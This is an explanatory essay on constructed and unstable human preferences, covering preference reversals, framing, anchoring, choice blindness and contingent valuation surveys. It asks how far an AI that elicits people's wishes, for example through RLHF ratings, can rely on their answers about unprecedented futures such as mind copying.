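# Constructed and unstable human preferences about unprecedented futures

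## What constructed preferences are and why deference depends on them

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question about it, rather than one they already held and recall from memory. Psychologists and economists have studied such preferences since the late 1960s, mostly with gambles, consumer goods and public projects. More recently, the subject has become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system that acts on what people want must first find out what they want, usually by asking. Some of those questions will be about worlds that nobody has lived in.

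A survey could ask in different ways whether people should be able to copy their minds, that is, run a working duplicate of their memories and character on a computer. One version might ask, "Should adults be free to copy their mind, so that they can carry on after their body dies?" Another might ask, "Should adults be free to create a second person with all their memories and an equal claim to their home, savings and family?" A careful survey writer could defend either wording. The first brings survival to mind, while the second suggests two people with a claim to the same life. Many people could honestly say yes to one and, a week later, no to the other.

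A person whose answer changes with the wording of a question may have a settled view that the wordings distort in opposite directions, or may have had no view until a survey asked for one. An AI that means to act on the answer needs to know which is true, because if the person had no prior view, the AI would be acting on whatever the wording favored.

### Preferences, methods and two kinds of quality

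In economics, a person prefers one option to another when they rank it higher, all things considered. Standard theory also assumes that people can compare any two options, and that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. An elicitation method is a procedure for finding out how someone ranks options, such as having them choose between the options, name a price, give ratings or answer interview questions.

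Theories of rational choice also require procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking give the same ordering of options. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) compares this requirement to weighing. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on either side of a pan balance or weigh each in turn on a sliding scale, and both methods put the objects in the same order. Choosing between two options is like using the pan balance, and pricing them one at a time is like using the sliding scale, but choosing and pricing often give different orders. People pick one gamble and then ask a higher price for the other, which researchers call a preference reversal. Tversky and Thaler (1990), in *Anomalies*, concluded that someone who sets a higher price on A than on B would not always choose A over B.

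A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by describing the same options in different words. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, count it as a violation of the same principle of invariance. For example, people like a medical treatment better when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. Subtraction confirms that both sentences describe the same treatment, but there is no such check for questions about copying minds. Someone who reads "carry on after their body dies" may conclude that the copy is the original person, someone who reads "a second person" may conclude the opposite, and philosophers have not settled who is right. So when answers to a question like this change with the wording, part of the change may be a framing effect and part may be a difference in what people took the facts to be, and the two are hard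 to separate.

Reliability is how consistently a person gives the same answer when asked again. Validity is how well the answer reflects what the person values rather than how the question was asked. Highly unreliable answers cannot be very valid, but a perfectly reliable answer may still be arbitrary.

*Coherent Arbitrariness*, a 2003 set of six experiments by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, showed that an arbitrary number can shape preferences that then look stable. In one experiment, 132 people at MIT heard a thirty-second scream over headphones. Some were asked whether, hypothetically, they would hear it again for 10 cents, others were asked the same about 50 cents, and the rest were given no figure. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, over nine rounds with real money. The people who had seen the 10-cent figure asked for 39.82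 cents on average, and those who had seen the 50-cent figure asked for 59.60. Each person consistently asked for more money for longer sounds, and the effect of the initial figure did not fade with experience. A researcher who only repeated the question would have recorded steady, sensible answers and might have concluded that people had a stable price for the noise, even though the experimenters' choice of figure accounted for a gap of about 20 cents between the two groups.

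The arbitrariness had limits. In another of the experiments, business students first considered whether they would buy each of several products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The fifth of the class with the highest digits then offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. But more than 95% of the class valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so their ranking of the two was very firm even though their price for the keyboard was not. Maniadis, Tufano and List later reported that they had failed to reproduce the anchoring result, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue in *A Misdiagnosed Failure-to-Replicate*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that the new results are consistent with the original ones.

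### Three umpires

Tversky and Thaler used an exchange among three baseball umpires to distinguish views of what a value is. One says he calls pitches as he sees them. On the corresponding view, a value exists the way a body temperature does, and people report it as best they can, possibly with a bias. The two surveys about copying minds would then be imperfect measurements of people's values, and a researcher who knew how each one errs could correct for it.

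Another umpire says he calls pitches as they are. In his view, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table, so anyone who reads both surveys carefully should give the same answer to each. The remaining umpire says the pitches "ain't nothing till I call them". In his view, people often construct their values when asked about them. Each survey about copying minds then produces its own opinion, and neither is a distorted version of a truer one.

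Tversky and Thaler thought the research on preference reversals fitted this last view best. Slovic, who opens his review with their passage, reached the same conclusion after reviewing more than two decades of studies. He wrote that people build their preferences on the spot, using whatever shortcut the task prompts, rather than read them off a "master list". They start from a number at hand and adjust it, or lean on the most important attribute, or ignore what the options have in common. He made the claim about choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, homes and surgical treatments, which leaves room for settled preferences about everyday things such as breakfast. He also asked in what sense preferences exist at all if different procedures produce different orderings, but his review does not really answer the question.

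The idea predates the review. *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter Slovic wrote with Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein and first published in 1980, lists what can go wrong when people are unsure what they want. A question may confuse them, which adds random error. It may hint at the correct response, which pushes everyone's answers in the same direction. Or it may suggest more clarity than people have, so that vague leanings come out as extreme judgments. Asking a second time would expose the random error but not the effect of a hint that works the same way both times.

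Constructed preferences still draw on values people already hold. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, describe people as building specific preferences out of more basic values, using cues from a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, separate short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values such as security and benevolence, and they hold that the abstract values are fairly persistent. Someone may care about both security and personal freedom for decades and still have no opinion on copying minds until they are asked in a survey. Their answer would partly reflect their values, but the wording of the question would affect which of the two values influenced it more.

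### Why an AI would ask, and what it takes for granted

An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them. Acting on a wrong guess may do harm, possibly irreversible harm, and asking usually takes little effort. People also seem to know things about their own wishes that an outside observer does not. Deference means asking people and letting their answer decide what the AI does. The case for it depends on the answer being a better guide than the AI's own guess, and in formal models the benefit of deference depends on how noisy the answer is.

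Much current practice assumes that people's answers are good enough. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to human judgment, people compare or rate a model's responses. A second model learns to predict those judgments, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this assumes that each rater has a preference about the response, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal when raters disagree.

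*Prompts to Proxies* (2025), which describes a method for imitating a population's survey answers with a group of language models, contains a formal version of the same picture:

p → r → p̂

Here p is a hidden human preference, r is the survey response it produces, and p̂ is the estimate of p that a learning procedure recovers from r. This model assumes that p exists before the survey and that the survey measures it imperfectly. If there was no p before the survey, the procedure still returns a p̂, and one round of answers doesn't show that p was missing.

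Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such signs by comparing raters with themselves. In one public dataset, the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale for about a fifth of near-duplicate pairs. They then examined 44 of these cases in which the exchange was identical word for word. One rater had scored the same chatbot greeting, a reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from someone who holds no view on the question, and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they had picked the cases for their inconsistency, these counts do not show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also note that repeated ratings cannot catch a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", since that rater will answer consistently about something other than what the researchers meant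 to measure.

How an AI learns people's preferences matters even when they do have preferences to report. In Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI either by writing a prompt or by making choices. Choices gave more accurate predictions, and as few as two predicted as well as a prompt. Participants often misjudged which method was more accurate and picked the worse one, which suggests that an AI cannot solve the problem by asking people which method they prefer.

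Slovic recounts the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that a doctor seeking informed consent helps construct the preference the doctor means to respect, by explaining and framing the options before recording the patient's answer. MacLean had no simple rule for handling this. He thought doctors should help construct preferences consciously and without dominating the patient, which takes more back-and-forth than a normal consultation. An AI that puts one wording to millions of people would frame their choices on a far larger scale, and probably with less back-and-forth.

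### What makes a future unprecedented

An unprecedented future is a state of the world that nobody has lived in and that differs in kind from the present, such as a world of copied minds. Many choices, by contrast, are unfamiliar only to the person who faces them. Someone thinking about emigrating has never emigrated, but millions of others have. A world of copied minds would lack four things that help people form steady judgments about ordinary life.

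Nobody has experienced an unprecedented future. *Rethinking value elicitation for personal consequential decisions* (1999) warns that formal decision analysis can be unhelpful when people cannot visualize the experience that would follow from a choice, and suggests that they discover their values best by choosing and experimenting. A person can experiment with a new job, but hardly with a new kind of society. Even a trial may not be enough. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, presents three studies in which people sometimes had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after they had sampled it.

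People forming preferences about unprecedented futures also have no one with experience to consult, whereas a patient facing an amputation can talk to people who have had one. Everyone who answers a survey about copied minds draws on the same films, novels and arguments, so ten thousand more respondents would not add what one person who had lived in a world with copied minds could tell us.

People also get no feedback on their earlier judgments of this kind. In the studies that Slovic reviews, preference reversals survived higher stakes and economists' attempts to discredit them, but disappeared in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People's views about copied minds never face such conditions. Even in those markets, people may have learned little more than consistency, since Ariely and colleagues warn that consistent choices need not reveal true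 preferences.

The people who eventually judge the new world will also have been changed by it. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that values differ between generations, in part because of conditions early in life, and that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak. If a society permits copying and its grandchildren approve, their approval might show that the decision was right, or only that copying seems normal to anyone who grew up among copies.

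These gaps vary in size. Life on another planet has partial precedents in submarines and Antarctic stations, while a world of copied minds has almost none.

### Judging a state and approving a plan

People might evaluate a future state, such as a world in which anyone can copy their mind, or decide whether to approve a long-range plan, such as forty years of research, trial copies and new inheritance law intended to lead to that world. Approving the plan requires judging the state and also forecasting where the plan would lead, including how it could go wrong. In the simplest model, a plan's value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability under the plan.

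Suppose two people agree that success would be worth 10 and a botched attempt would be worth −100. One puts the chance of a botched attempt at 5%, which makes the plan worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and says yes. The other puts it at 20%, which makes the plan worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and says no. An AI that records only their answers cannot tell that they disagree about the odds, and it might wrongly conclude that they want different futures.

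Better information can correct a bad forecast, but it does less to correct a value that someone has just constructed, because the new information may act as another frame. Psychological biases affect forecasts too. Kahneman and Tversky found that people give too much weight to certain outcomes and improbable events, compared with events of moderate probability, and a long plan involves many improbable events. For a technical plan, people would probably get their forecast from the AI that is asking for approval, so their approval would be poor evidence that the forecast was sound. People's opinions of a forty-year plan will also change before it ends, and many of those who review it in year thirty will have spent their whole adult lives under it.

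## Laboratory experiments on framing, response mode, anchors and swapped choices

Laboratory experiments give the clearest evidence that people construct preferences, because a researcher can hold the options fixed and change only the way of asking. Any resulting shift in the answers is a method effect, meaning it comes from how the researcher asked. The options are mostly small bets, invented epidemics and short pieces of text, so applying the results to answers about the far future takes some argument.

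### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets with almost the same expected value, which is the average amount a bet would pay if someone played it many times. In each pair, the P bet offered a high probability of a modest win, and the $ bet offered a lower probability of a large one. One P bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Its partner had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values were:

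P bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

$ bet: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The bets' average payoffs differ by a cent, so a sensible person could prefer either one. Procedure invariance requires only that someone who prefers the P bet also prices it higher.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. They chose the P bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) set a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. They had also marked how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, and their preferences were just as strong in the pairs where they later contradicted themselves, so they were not simply indifferent.

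No money was at stake in that experiment. In another, the researchers tested 14 students one at a time, reminded them of their earlier answers, let them change their minds, and played the bets for cash on a roulette wheel. The wheel also produced a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for that amount, and otherwise played it. Under this rule, students did best by stating their true price, since someone who asks 600 points for a bet worth 400 to them will sometimes miss a sale at 500. Reversals became less common but still occurred.

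| Experiment | People | Price they named | Stakes | Of P-bet choices, share where the $ bet got the higher price | Of $-bet choices, share where the P bet got the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| II | 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| III | 14 | Lowest selling price | Real | 56% | 11% |

If people were only making random slips, the last two columns would be much closer together. In the second experiment, students who named a selling price for the $ bets asked, on average, $3.56 more than the bets' expected value, while students who named a buying price offered 4 cents less than the expected value of theirs.

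Lichtenstein and Slovic also kept a transcript of an interview with one student about two bets with expected values of 385 and 386 points. He had chosen the safer bet all three times, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes. His preference looks consistent under either method alone, and the reversal appears only when his choices are compared with his prices.

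Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino. In their *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, gamblers reversed their preferences for bets with negative as well as positive expected value. Slovic reports that for one pair of bets, each worth nine chips on average, the gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the P bet set a higher price on the $ bet.

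A person who answers this way can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose someone prefers the P bet but values it at $4 and the $ bet at $6. A trader sells them the $ bet for $6, swaps it for the P bet, which they prefer, and then buys the P bet back for $4. The person now has neither bet and is $2 poorer, and the trades can be repeated. Economists call such a person a money pump, and some participants persisted in the pattern.

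If this result holds up, it undermines the standard economic theory of choice. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) set out to show that it didn't hold up. They started from thirteen criticisms and possible flaws that would make reversals irrelevant to economics. They paid people according to their decisions, controlled for the order of the tasks and for money already won, and let people say that they were indifferent. They also had economists run the sessions, in case people acted strangely around psychologists. The reversals persisted despite these controls. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel then raised the stakes, and Reilly put the cash on the desk in front of each person. Both studies still found many reversals, though Reilly found somewhat fewer.

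Preference reversals had two plausible explanations. People's preferences might run in a circle, so that they prefer the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to some sum of cash, and that cash to the P bet. Or their preferences might be orderly when they choose but different when they set prices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), distinguished the two by checking people's prices against their choices between bets and cash. Someone who prices a bet at $6 but would rather have $5 in cash than the bet has overpriced it, judged by their own choices. Only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences. The other 90% came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, and overpricing the $ bet alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.

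The experiment shows that prices and choices disagree, but it doesn't establish that choices are the true measure of what people want. Slovic warns against drawing that conclusion, even though the word "overpricing" makes the prices sound like a mistake. An AI therefore could not fix the problem by using choices as the standard and correcting the prices.

The leading explanation for preference reversals is that people attend to whatever resembles the answer they have to give. Someone asked to price a bet in dollars focuses on the amount to be won, starts from that figure, and adjusts downward, usually not far enough. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced the money prizes with others such as a week of free films or dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Schkade and Johnson used a computer to record where people looked, and found that those who reversed spent a larger share of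 their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

The same explanation predicts reversals when there is no risk. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When choosing, 74% took the earlier payment. When asked how much immediate cash each payment was worth to them, 75% put a higher value on the later one. An AI would therefore conclude that people are impatient if it asked them to choose, and patient if it asked them for prices. A forty-year plan is harder to judge than a guaranteed payment, so there is little reason to expect people to be more consistent about it.

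### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, ran the best-known framing experiment. They told 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people in the United States. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first program was chosen by 72% of the students. Another 155 students read the same story with the programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the first program, though saving 200 out of 600 people is the same as losing 400.

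Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people prefer the sure gain to the gamble. Losing 400 people feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so they prefer the gamble to the sure loss. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

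If the two groups were otherwise alike, these percentages imply that at least half of the students would have given a different answer under the other wording. Up to half might have given the same answer under both wordings, but they cannot be identified because each student saw only one version.

One objection is that the two versions don't mean the same thing in ordinary English. "200 people will be saved" might mean that at least 200 will be. If so, the sure program is better than the arithmetic suggests, and students who prefer it are reading the question sensibly. David Mandel argued that this ambiguity produces most or all of the effect. Researchers at Data Colada tested his claim with new participants and more precise wording, and reported that the framing effect remained.

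Larger replications have also supported the framing effect. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a project known as Many Labs, researchers repeated 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, including gain and loss framing, which Klein et al. list among the 13 in their description of the project's data. The results generally did not depend on whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or whether they were American.

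McDonald et al. (2021) estimated the average framing effect on moral judgments, which are closer to judgments about future societies than bets are. They pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an effect of d = 0.50 where different people saw different frames. The number d is the gap between two groups' average answers, in standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question, 0.50 corresponds to about 61% saying yes under one wording and 39% under the other. The original disease result works out at about 1.2. McDonald et al. also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, so the true average may be lower than 0.50.

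An effect of that size could decide a referendum, but most people may still hold a view that survives rewording. By the same reasoning as before, a split of 61 to 39 means that at least 22% of people would answer differently, and the rest might not. An AI that finds a framing effect in its survey shouldn't discard the whole survey, but it can't tell from one wording which respondents would change their answers under another.

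Tversky and Kahneman's paper has two further experiments that get less attention and bear more directly on plans. In one, 150 people faced two decisions together. They could take a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000, and they could accept a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, which 73% picked, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Only 3% picked the opposite combination. Yet when the researchers added the options up for 86 other people, the comparison looked like this:

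Popular combination: 25% chance to win $240, 75% chance to lose $760

Unpopular combination: 25% chance to win $250, 75% chance to lose $750

All 86 chose the second option. They needed no theory of value to see that it was better, and people had missed this only because they saw the parts separately. Long-range plans nearly always come in parts. People might approve the research, then the trials, then the new inheritance law, each for decent reasons, and end up with a package they would all reject if they saw it whole.

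The other experiment used a two-stage game. Players had a 75% chance of going home with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they could have $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose in advance, and 74% chose the $30 option. Over the whole game, the choice was between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and when other people faced those odds directly, only 42% chose the $30 option. The researchers call this the pseudocertainty effect. Describing the last step of a risky plan as guaranteed once the earlier steps succeed would make the plan more attractive, even if the writer did not intend to deceive.

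### Starting figures

In the experiments described earlier, people selling a bet started from the amount they could win. In the scream and keyboard experiments, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec gave people an irrelevant starting figure. They called the result coherent arbitrariness, because the valuations were arbitrary in level but orderly relative to one another. A plausible mechanism is that the first answer becomes the reference for all the later ones. Someone who has priced 30 seconds of noise at 40 cents will sensibly price 60 seconds higher, so the arbitrary first figure affects the later ones too.

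The strength of this effect for goods that people buy is unsettled, because researchers dispute whether the results of Maniadis, Tufano and List conflict with the original ones. Anchoring has a better record for other kinds of judgment. Klein et al. list an anchoring effect from 1995 among the 13 effects that Many Labs repeated, and it replicated. So there is little doubt that anchoring exists, but a claim that people's prices are mostly invented would rest on fewer and more contested data.

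Asking people only to rank futures, without putting figures on them, doesn't quite avoid the problem, because preference reversals show that rankings can also depend on the method. People ranked the keyboard above the trackball, and a short scream above a long one, because there was hardly any argument for the reverse. The P bet and the $ bet each have advantages, and their ranking changed with the method. Questions about copied minds resemble the choice between the bets, since they set survival and freedom against security and the claims of other people. If nearly everybody agrees that one future is worse, such as extinction by torture, any reasonable method will probably show it.

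### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the one they preferred. The researchers then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other and asked people to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often explained confidently and in detail why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

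In an older experiment, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings, and shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. No one mentioned position as a reason, and the shoppers instead described differences in quality that did not exist. Both experiments suggest that people can construct their explanation of a preference as well as the preference itself, so asking for an explanation may not confirm the preference.

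Wenbin Wu applied the method to AI training in *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026). Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one, a task of the kind that produces data for RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked the person to justify it. For four of the 20, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

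One participant, asked why Lucifer is known as the morning star, picked an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the devil. The page then displayed a different answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

The 91% is probably an upper limit on true blindness, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person wrote that the displayed answer was not the one they had selected. Anyone who noticed but didn't say so was counted as blind. Some of the justifications fitted the original answer better than the swapped one, which suggests that some people partly remembered their choice but didn't object. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine people who could describe it had never objected. Wu replies that a company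 collecting labels gets the same data from someone who doubts silently as from someone who notices nothing. That's true, but the difference matters for whether the person had a preference.

Wu also trained reward models, which learn to predict raters' judgments, on data with some of the labels deliberately swapped. Wu had to swap between one-sixth and one-third of the labels to halve the strength of the learned signal. Moderate swapping hardly changed the models' accuracy at picking the better of two answers (it fell 0.9 percentage points with a tenth of the labels swapped), so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the damage.

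The paper has a single author and 50 participants from one recruitment site, so its exact figure may not be reliable. The participants also had little reason to care, as they were judging short texts by strangers on subjects they hadn't picked. Detection was higher in earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, where people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps as they happened. Those are still low rates for views that people argue about. Swaps can also affect later choices. In later work that Wu cites, people carried the swapped face preferences into new choices, and reversed answers on political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

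A question about copied minds is morally serious, like the political attitudes, but most people have not rehearsed a position on it, which makes it more like the unfamiliar texts. A careful AI might summarize a person's view and ask, "Is this what you meant?" If the summary is wrong, many people would probably agree to it anyway, add a reason, and afterwards hold the view the AI attributed to them. Asking for confirmation is a good habit, but in these experiments people would have confirmed the wrong answer most of the time.

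### Practice, incentives and feedback

Economists reply that most laboratory participants are doing a strange task for the first time, for little money, with no chance to learn from the results. Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to explain the reversals away, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but find out what they are through practice, with real incentives and feedback. On this view, early answers are noisy first attempts and poor evidence of what people prefer.

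Some evidence supports the hypothesis. According to Slovic, reversals disappeared in the market experiments of Chu and Chu in 1990 and of Cox and Grether a few years later. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) compared people's decisions inside and outside markets, and varied the pay, repetition and information they received. Other researchers who ran repeated auctions found the usual reversals in people's opening prices and smaller ones, in dollars, in their closing prices. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals ran about equally in both directions, as would be expected from random error but not from a method that pushes everyone the same way.

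Reversals persisted in two other markets, one in which Knez and Smith let people trade the bets with one another, and one in which Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien used a trading procedure that turned inconsistent people into money pumps. Collins and James (2015) describe Cox and Grether's success more modestly than Slovic does, as a reduction in how often reversals occurred. The evidence suggests that some combinations of repetition, feedback and penalties remove most reversals, but that neither trading nor money is enough alone.

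Even where the reversals vanish, people may have learned only to be consistent. One way to tell would be to start people at different points and see whether practice brings them together. The scream experiment did roughly this, and its two groups stayed apart. Plott's defenders can fairly answer that nobody corrected the participants. But a money pump could not have corrected them either, because it takes money only from people whose answers contradict one another, and these people's answers were consistent even if their prices were arbitrary.

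A question about an unprecedented future can meet some of Plott's conditions. Repetition is easy, since an AI can ask as often as people will put up with it. Without any results to learn from, repetition mostly makes people familiar with the question, though some interview methods use practice on easier questions to steady the answers. Incentives are harder to arrange. An AI that really acts on the answers gives people a reason to think, but any one person's answer counts for very little, and its consequences would arrive decades later and fall mainly on others.

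The comparison with markets fails on feedback. A trader learns within minutes that a price was too high, but a society cannot try out copied minds and then go back to change its answer. Small trials would miss the effects of everybody having copies.

But some feedback doesn't require experience of the future. All 86 people who saw the two money decisions added together chose the better combination, without having to learn from an outcome. An AI could present a plan in a similar way by adding up its parts, giving the overall odds next to the odds at each stage, and describing each result in terms of both lives saved and lives lost. This would deal with mistakes that people recognize as soon as they see them. It would help less with the disease problem, where people who see both descriptions learn that they must give the same answer to each but still have to decide which answer to give.

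## Surveys that price unfamiliar public goods

For decades, governments have based decisions on stated preferences about unfamiliar goods. Their main tool is contingent valuation, a survey that describes something nobody sells, such as the survival of a species or an unpolluted coast, and asks people what they would pay for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*, a briefing for US legislators, describes it as a way to estimate nonuse value, roughly the value people place on things because they exist. Someone in Ohio who will never see Alaska may still care whether its coast is clean, but economists can't infer how much from what that person buys.

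*Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) reports that researchers have run thousands of these surveys in more than 130 countries, and that the US government has used them to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act. They are the longest-running attempt to act on people's stated wishes about goods they have never bought.

### What the surveys ask

A typical questionnaire describes a problem, a government program that would reduce it, and the cost to each household. It may then ask for the most the household would pay (an open-ended question), or name a price and ask for a yes or no, as in a referendum.

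These surveys became a subject of litigation after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. That year a US appeals court allowed public trustees to claim for nonuse losses that could be measured reliably. Alaska paid for a survey by Carson and others, who estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Other economists valued the lost recreation in the area at $4 million, so almost all of the estimated public loss came from the survey. By Carson's account, Exxon saw the results and settled for about $3 billion, including some $2 billion for response and restoration.

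### Three sizes of harm and nearly equal payments

Exxon had also hired researchers to test the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) tested whether people would pay more to prevent a larger harm. They recruited 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Each person read that migratory waterfowl die when they land in ponds of waste oil, and that a new federal rule could make owners cover the ponds with wire nets. The rule would raise the prices of oil products and most other things. After a reminder about income and expenses, respondents stated the most their household would agree to pay each year.

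The questionnaire had three versions, which differed only in how many birds the nets would save. The right-hand columns show averages from two statistical models that adjust for personal characteristics such as age and whether the person hunts.

| Birds saved each year | Share of 8.5 million birds, as described to people | Average payment | Median payment | Average, linear model | Average, log model |
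|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | $59 | $81 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 | $59 | $80 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 | $71 | $123 |

Economists call this scope insensitivity, valuing a large good little more than a small one of the same kind. Tests on the raw answers found no significant difference between the groups. The log model gave a somewhat higher value for 200,000 birds, but the difference was only marginally significant. According to the study, the gaps in the linear model would have been significant with samples at least twice as large. The study is therefore better evidence that payments rise very little than that they don't rise at all.

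A companion experiment with 1,607 people described a program to limit the damage from either small oil spills or all spills. When asked the open-ended question, people offered an average of $144 for small spills and $95 for all of them. A few large answers can shift an average a lot, so the reversal may mean little, but no test found that people would pay more for the larger program. The way the survey asked for a value mattered more than the size of the program. When the survey named a price of $1,000, 34% of people agreed to pay it, but only 3% offered that much when asked to name their own figure.

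Exxon paid for the study and the result suited the company, so suspicion is reasonable. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, wrote in 2010 that Exxon had not pressured them or guided their choice of research questions. But in the same edition, Desvousges thanked Exxon's people for guidance on all aspects of the research. He also recalled that he had expected the survey to pass the test easily and was surprised by the result. Alaska had an equally clear interest in a high estimate.

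A better objection is that people may have priced the share of birds saved rather than the number. A reader who saw "much less than 1%" and another who saw "about 2%" may both have concluded that the nets would save a small share of the birds. If so, their answers were sensible. Carson contrasts a good survey with the popular picture of a researcher who stops people in a mall to ask about sea otters. His team's Alaska questionnaire ran to 39 pages, plus maps, photographs and show cards.

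### Measuring how much size matters

Scope elasticity expresses the response to size as a single number. It is the exponent e in this formula:

payment = c × quantity^e

The constant c sets the general level of payments. If e is 1, a good twice as large gets twice the payment, and if e is 0, size makes no difference. With e = 0.2, a good 1,000 times larger is worth 1,000^0.2 times as much, which is about 4. To estimate e from two groups, a researcher divides the logarithm of the ratio of their payments by the logarithm of the ratio of the quantities. In the bird study the number of birds rose by a factor of 100, so the raw averages give:

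e = ln(88 / 80) / ln(100) ≈ 0.02

The linear model gives about 0.04 and the log model about 0.09.

An elasticity below 1 can be rational, because people have limited money and reasonably care less about each additional unit of a good as they get more of it. But the decline in the bird study is very abrupt. A household that pays $80 for 2,000 birds pays 4 cents a bird. The next 198,000 birds add $8, or about four thousandths of a cent each, which is 99.9% less per bird. Yet saving all 200,000 changes the population by only about 2%, so the later birds are almost as scarce as the earlier ones.

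### Buying moral satisfaction

If people are not paying for birds, they may be paying to feel they have done something good. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, argued for this explanation, starting from a survey about environmental services, which included disaster preparation, which in turn included equipment and trained staff for rescues. One group said how much they would pay for environmental services as a whole and then how much of that should go to the narrower goods. A second group started with disaster preparation, and a third was asked only about rescue equipment and staff.

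The median payment was $50 for all environmental services and also $50 for disaster preparation alone. The median for rescue equipment and staff was $25 among people asked only about that, $16 among those asked first about disaster preparation, and $1 among those asked first about environmental services. Economists call such results embedding effects, and Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction*, points out that these data contain two separate ones. Goods of very different size got the same payment, and the same good got very different payments depending on where it came in the questionnaire.

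Only the equal payments look like scope insensitivity. The drop from $25 to $1 can be explained by ordinary budgeting, since someone who has divided $50 among parks, wildlife, clean air and much else has little left for rescue equipment. Kahneman and Knetsch had more direct evidence for their own explanation. They asked other people to rate the moral satisfaction they would get from contributing to various causes, and these ratings predicted how the causes ranked by willingness to pay.

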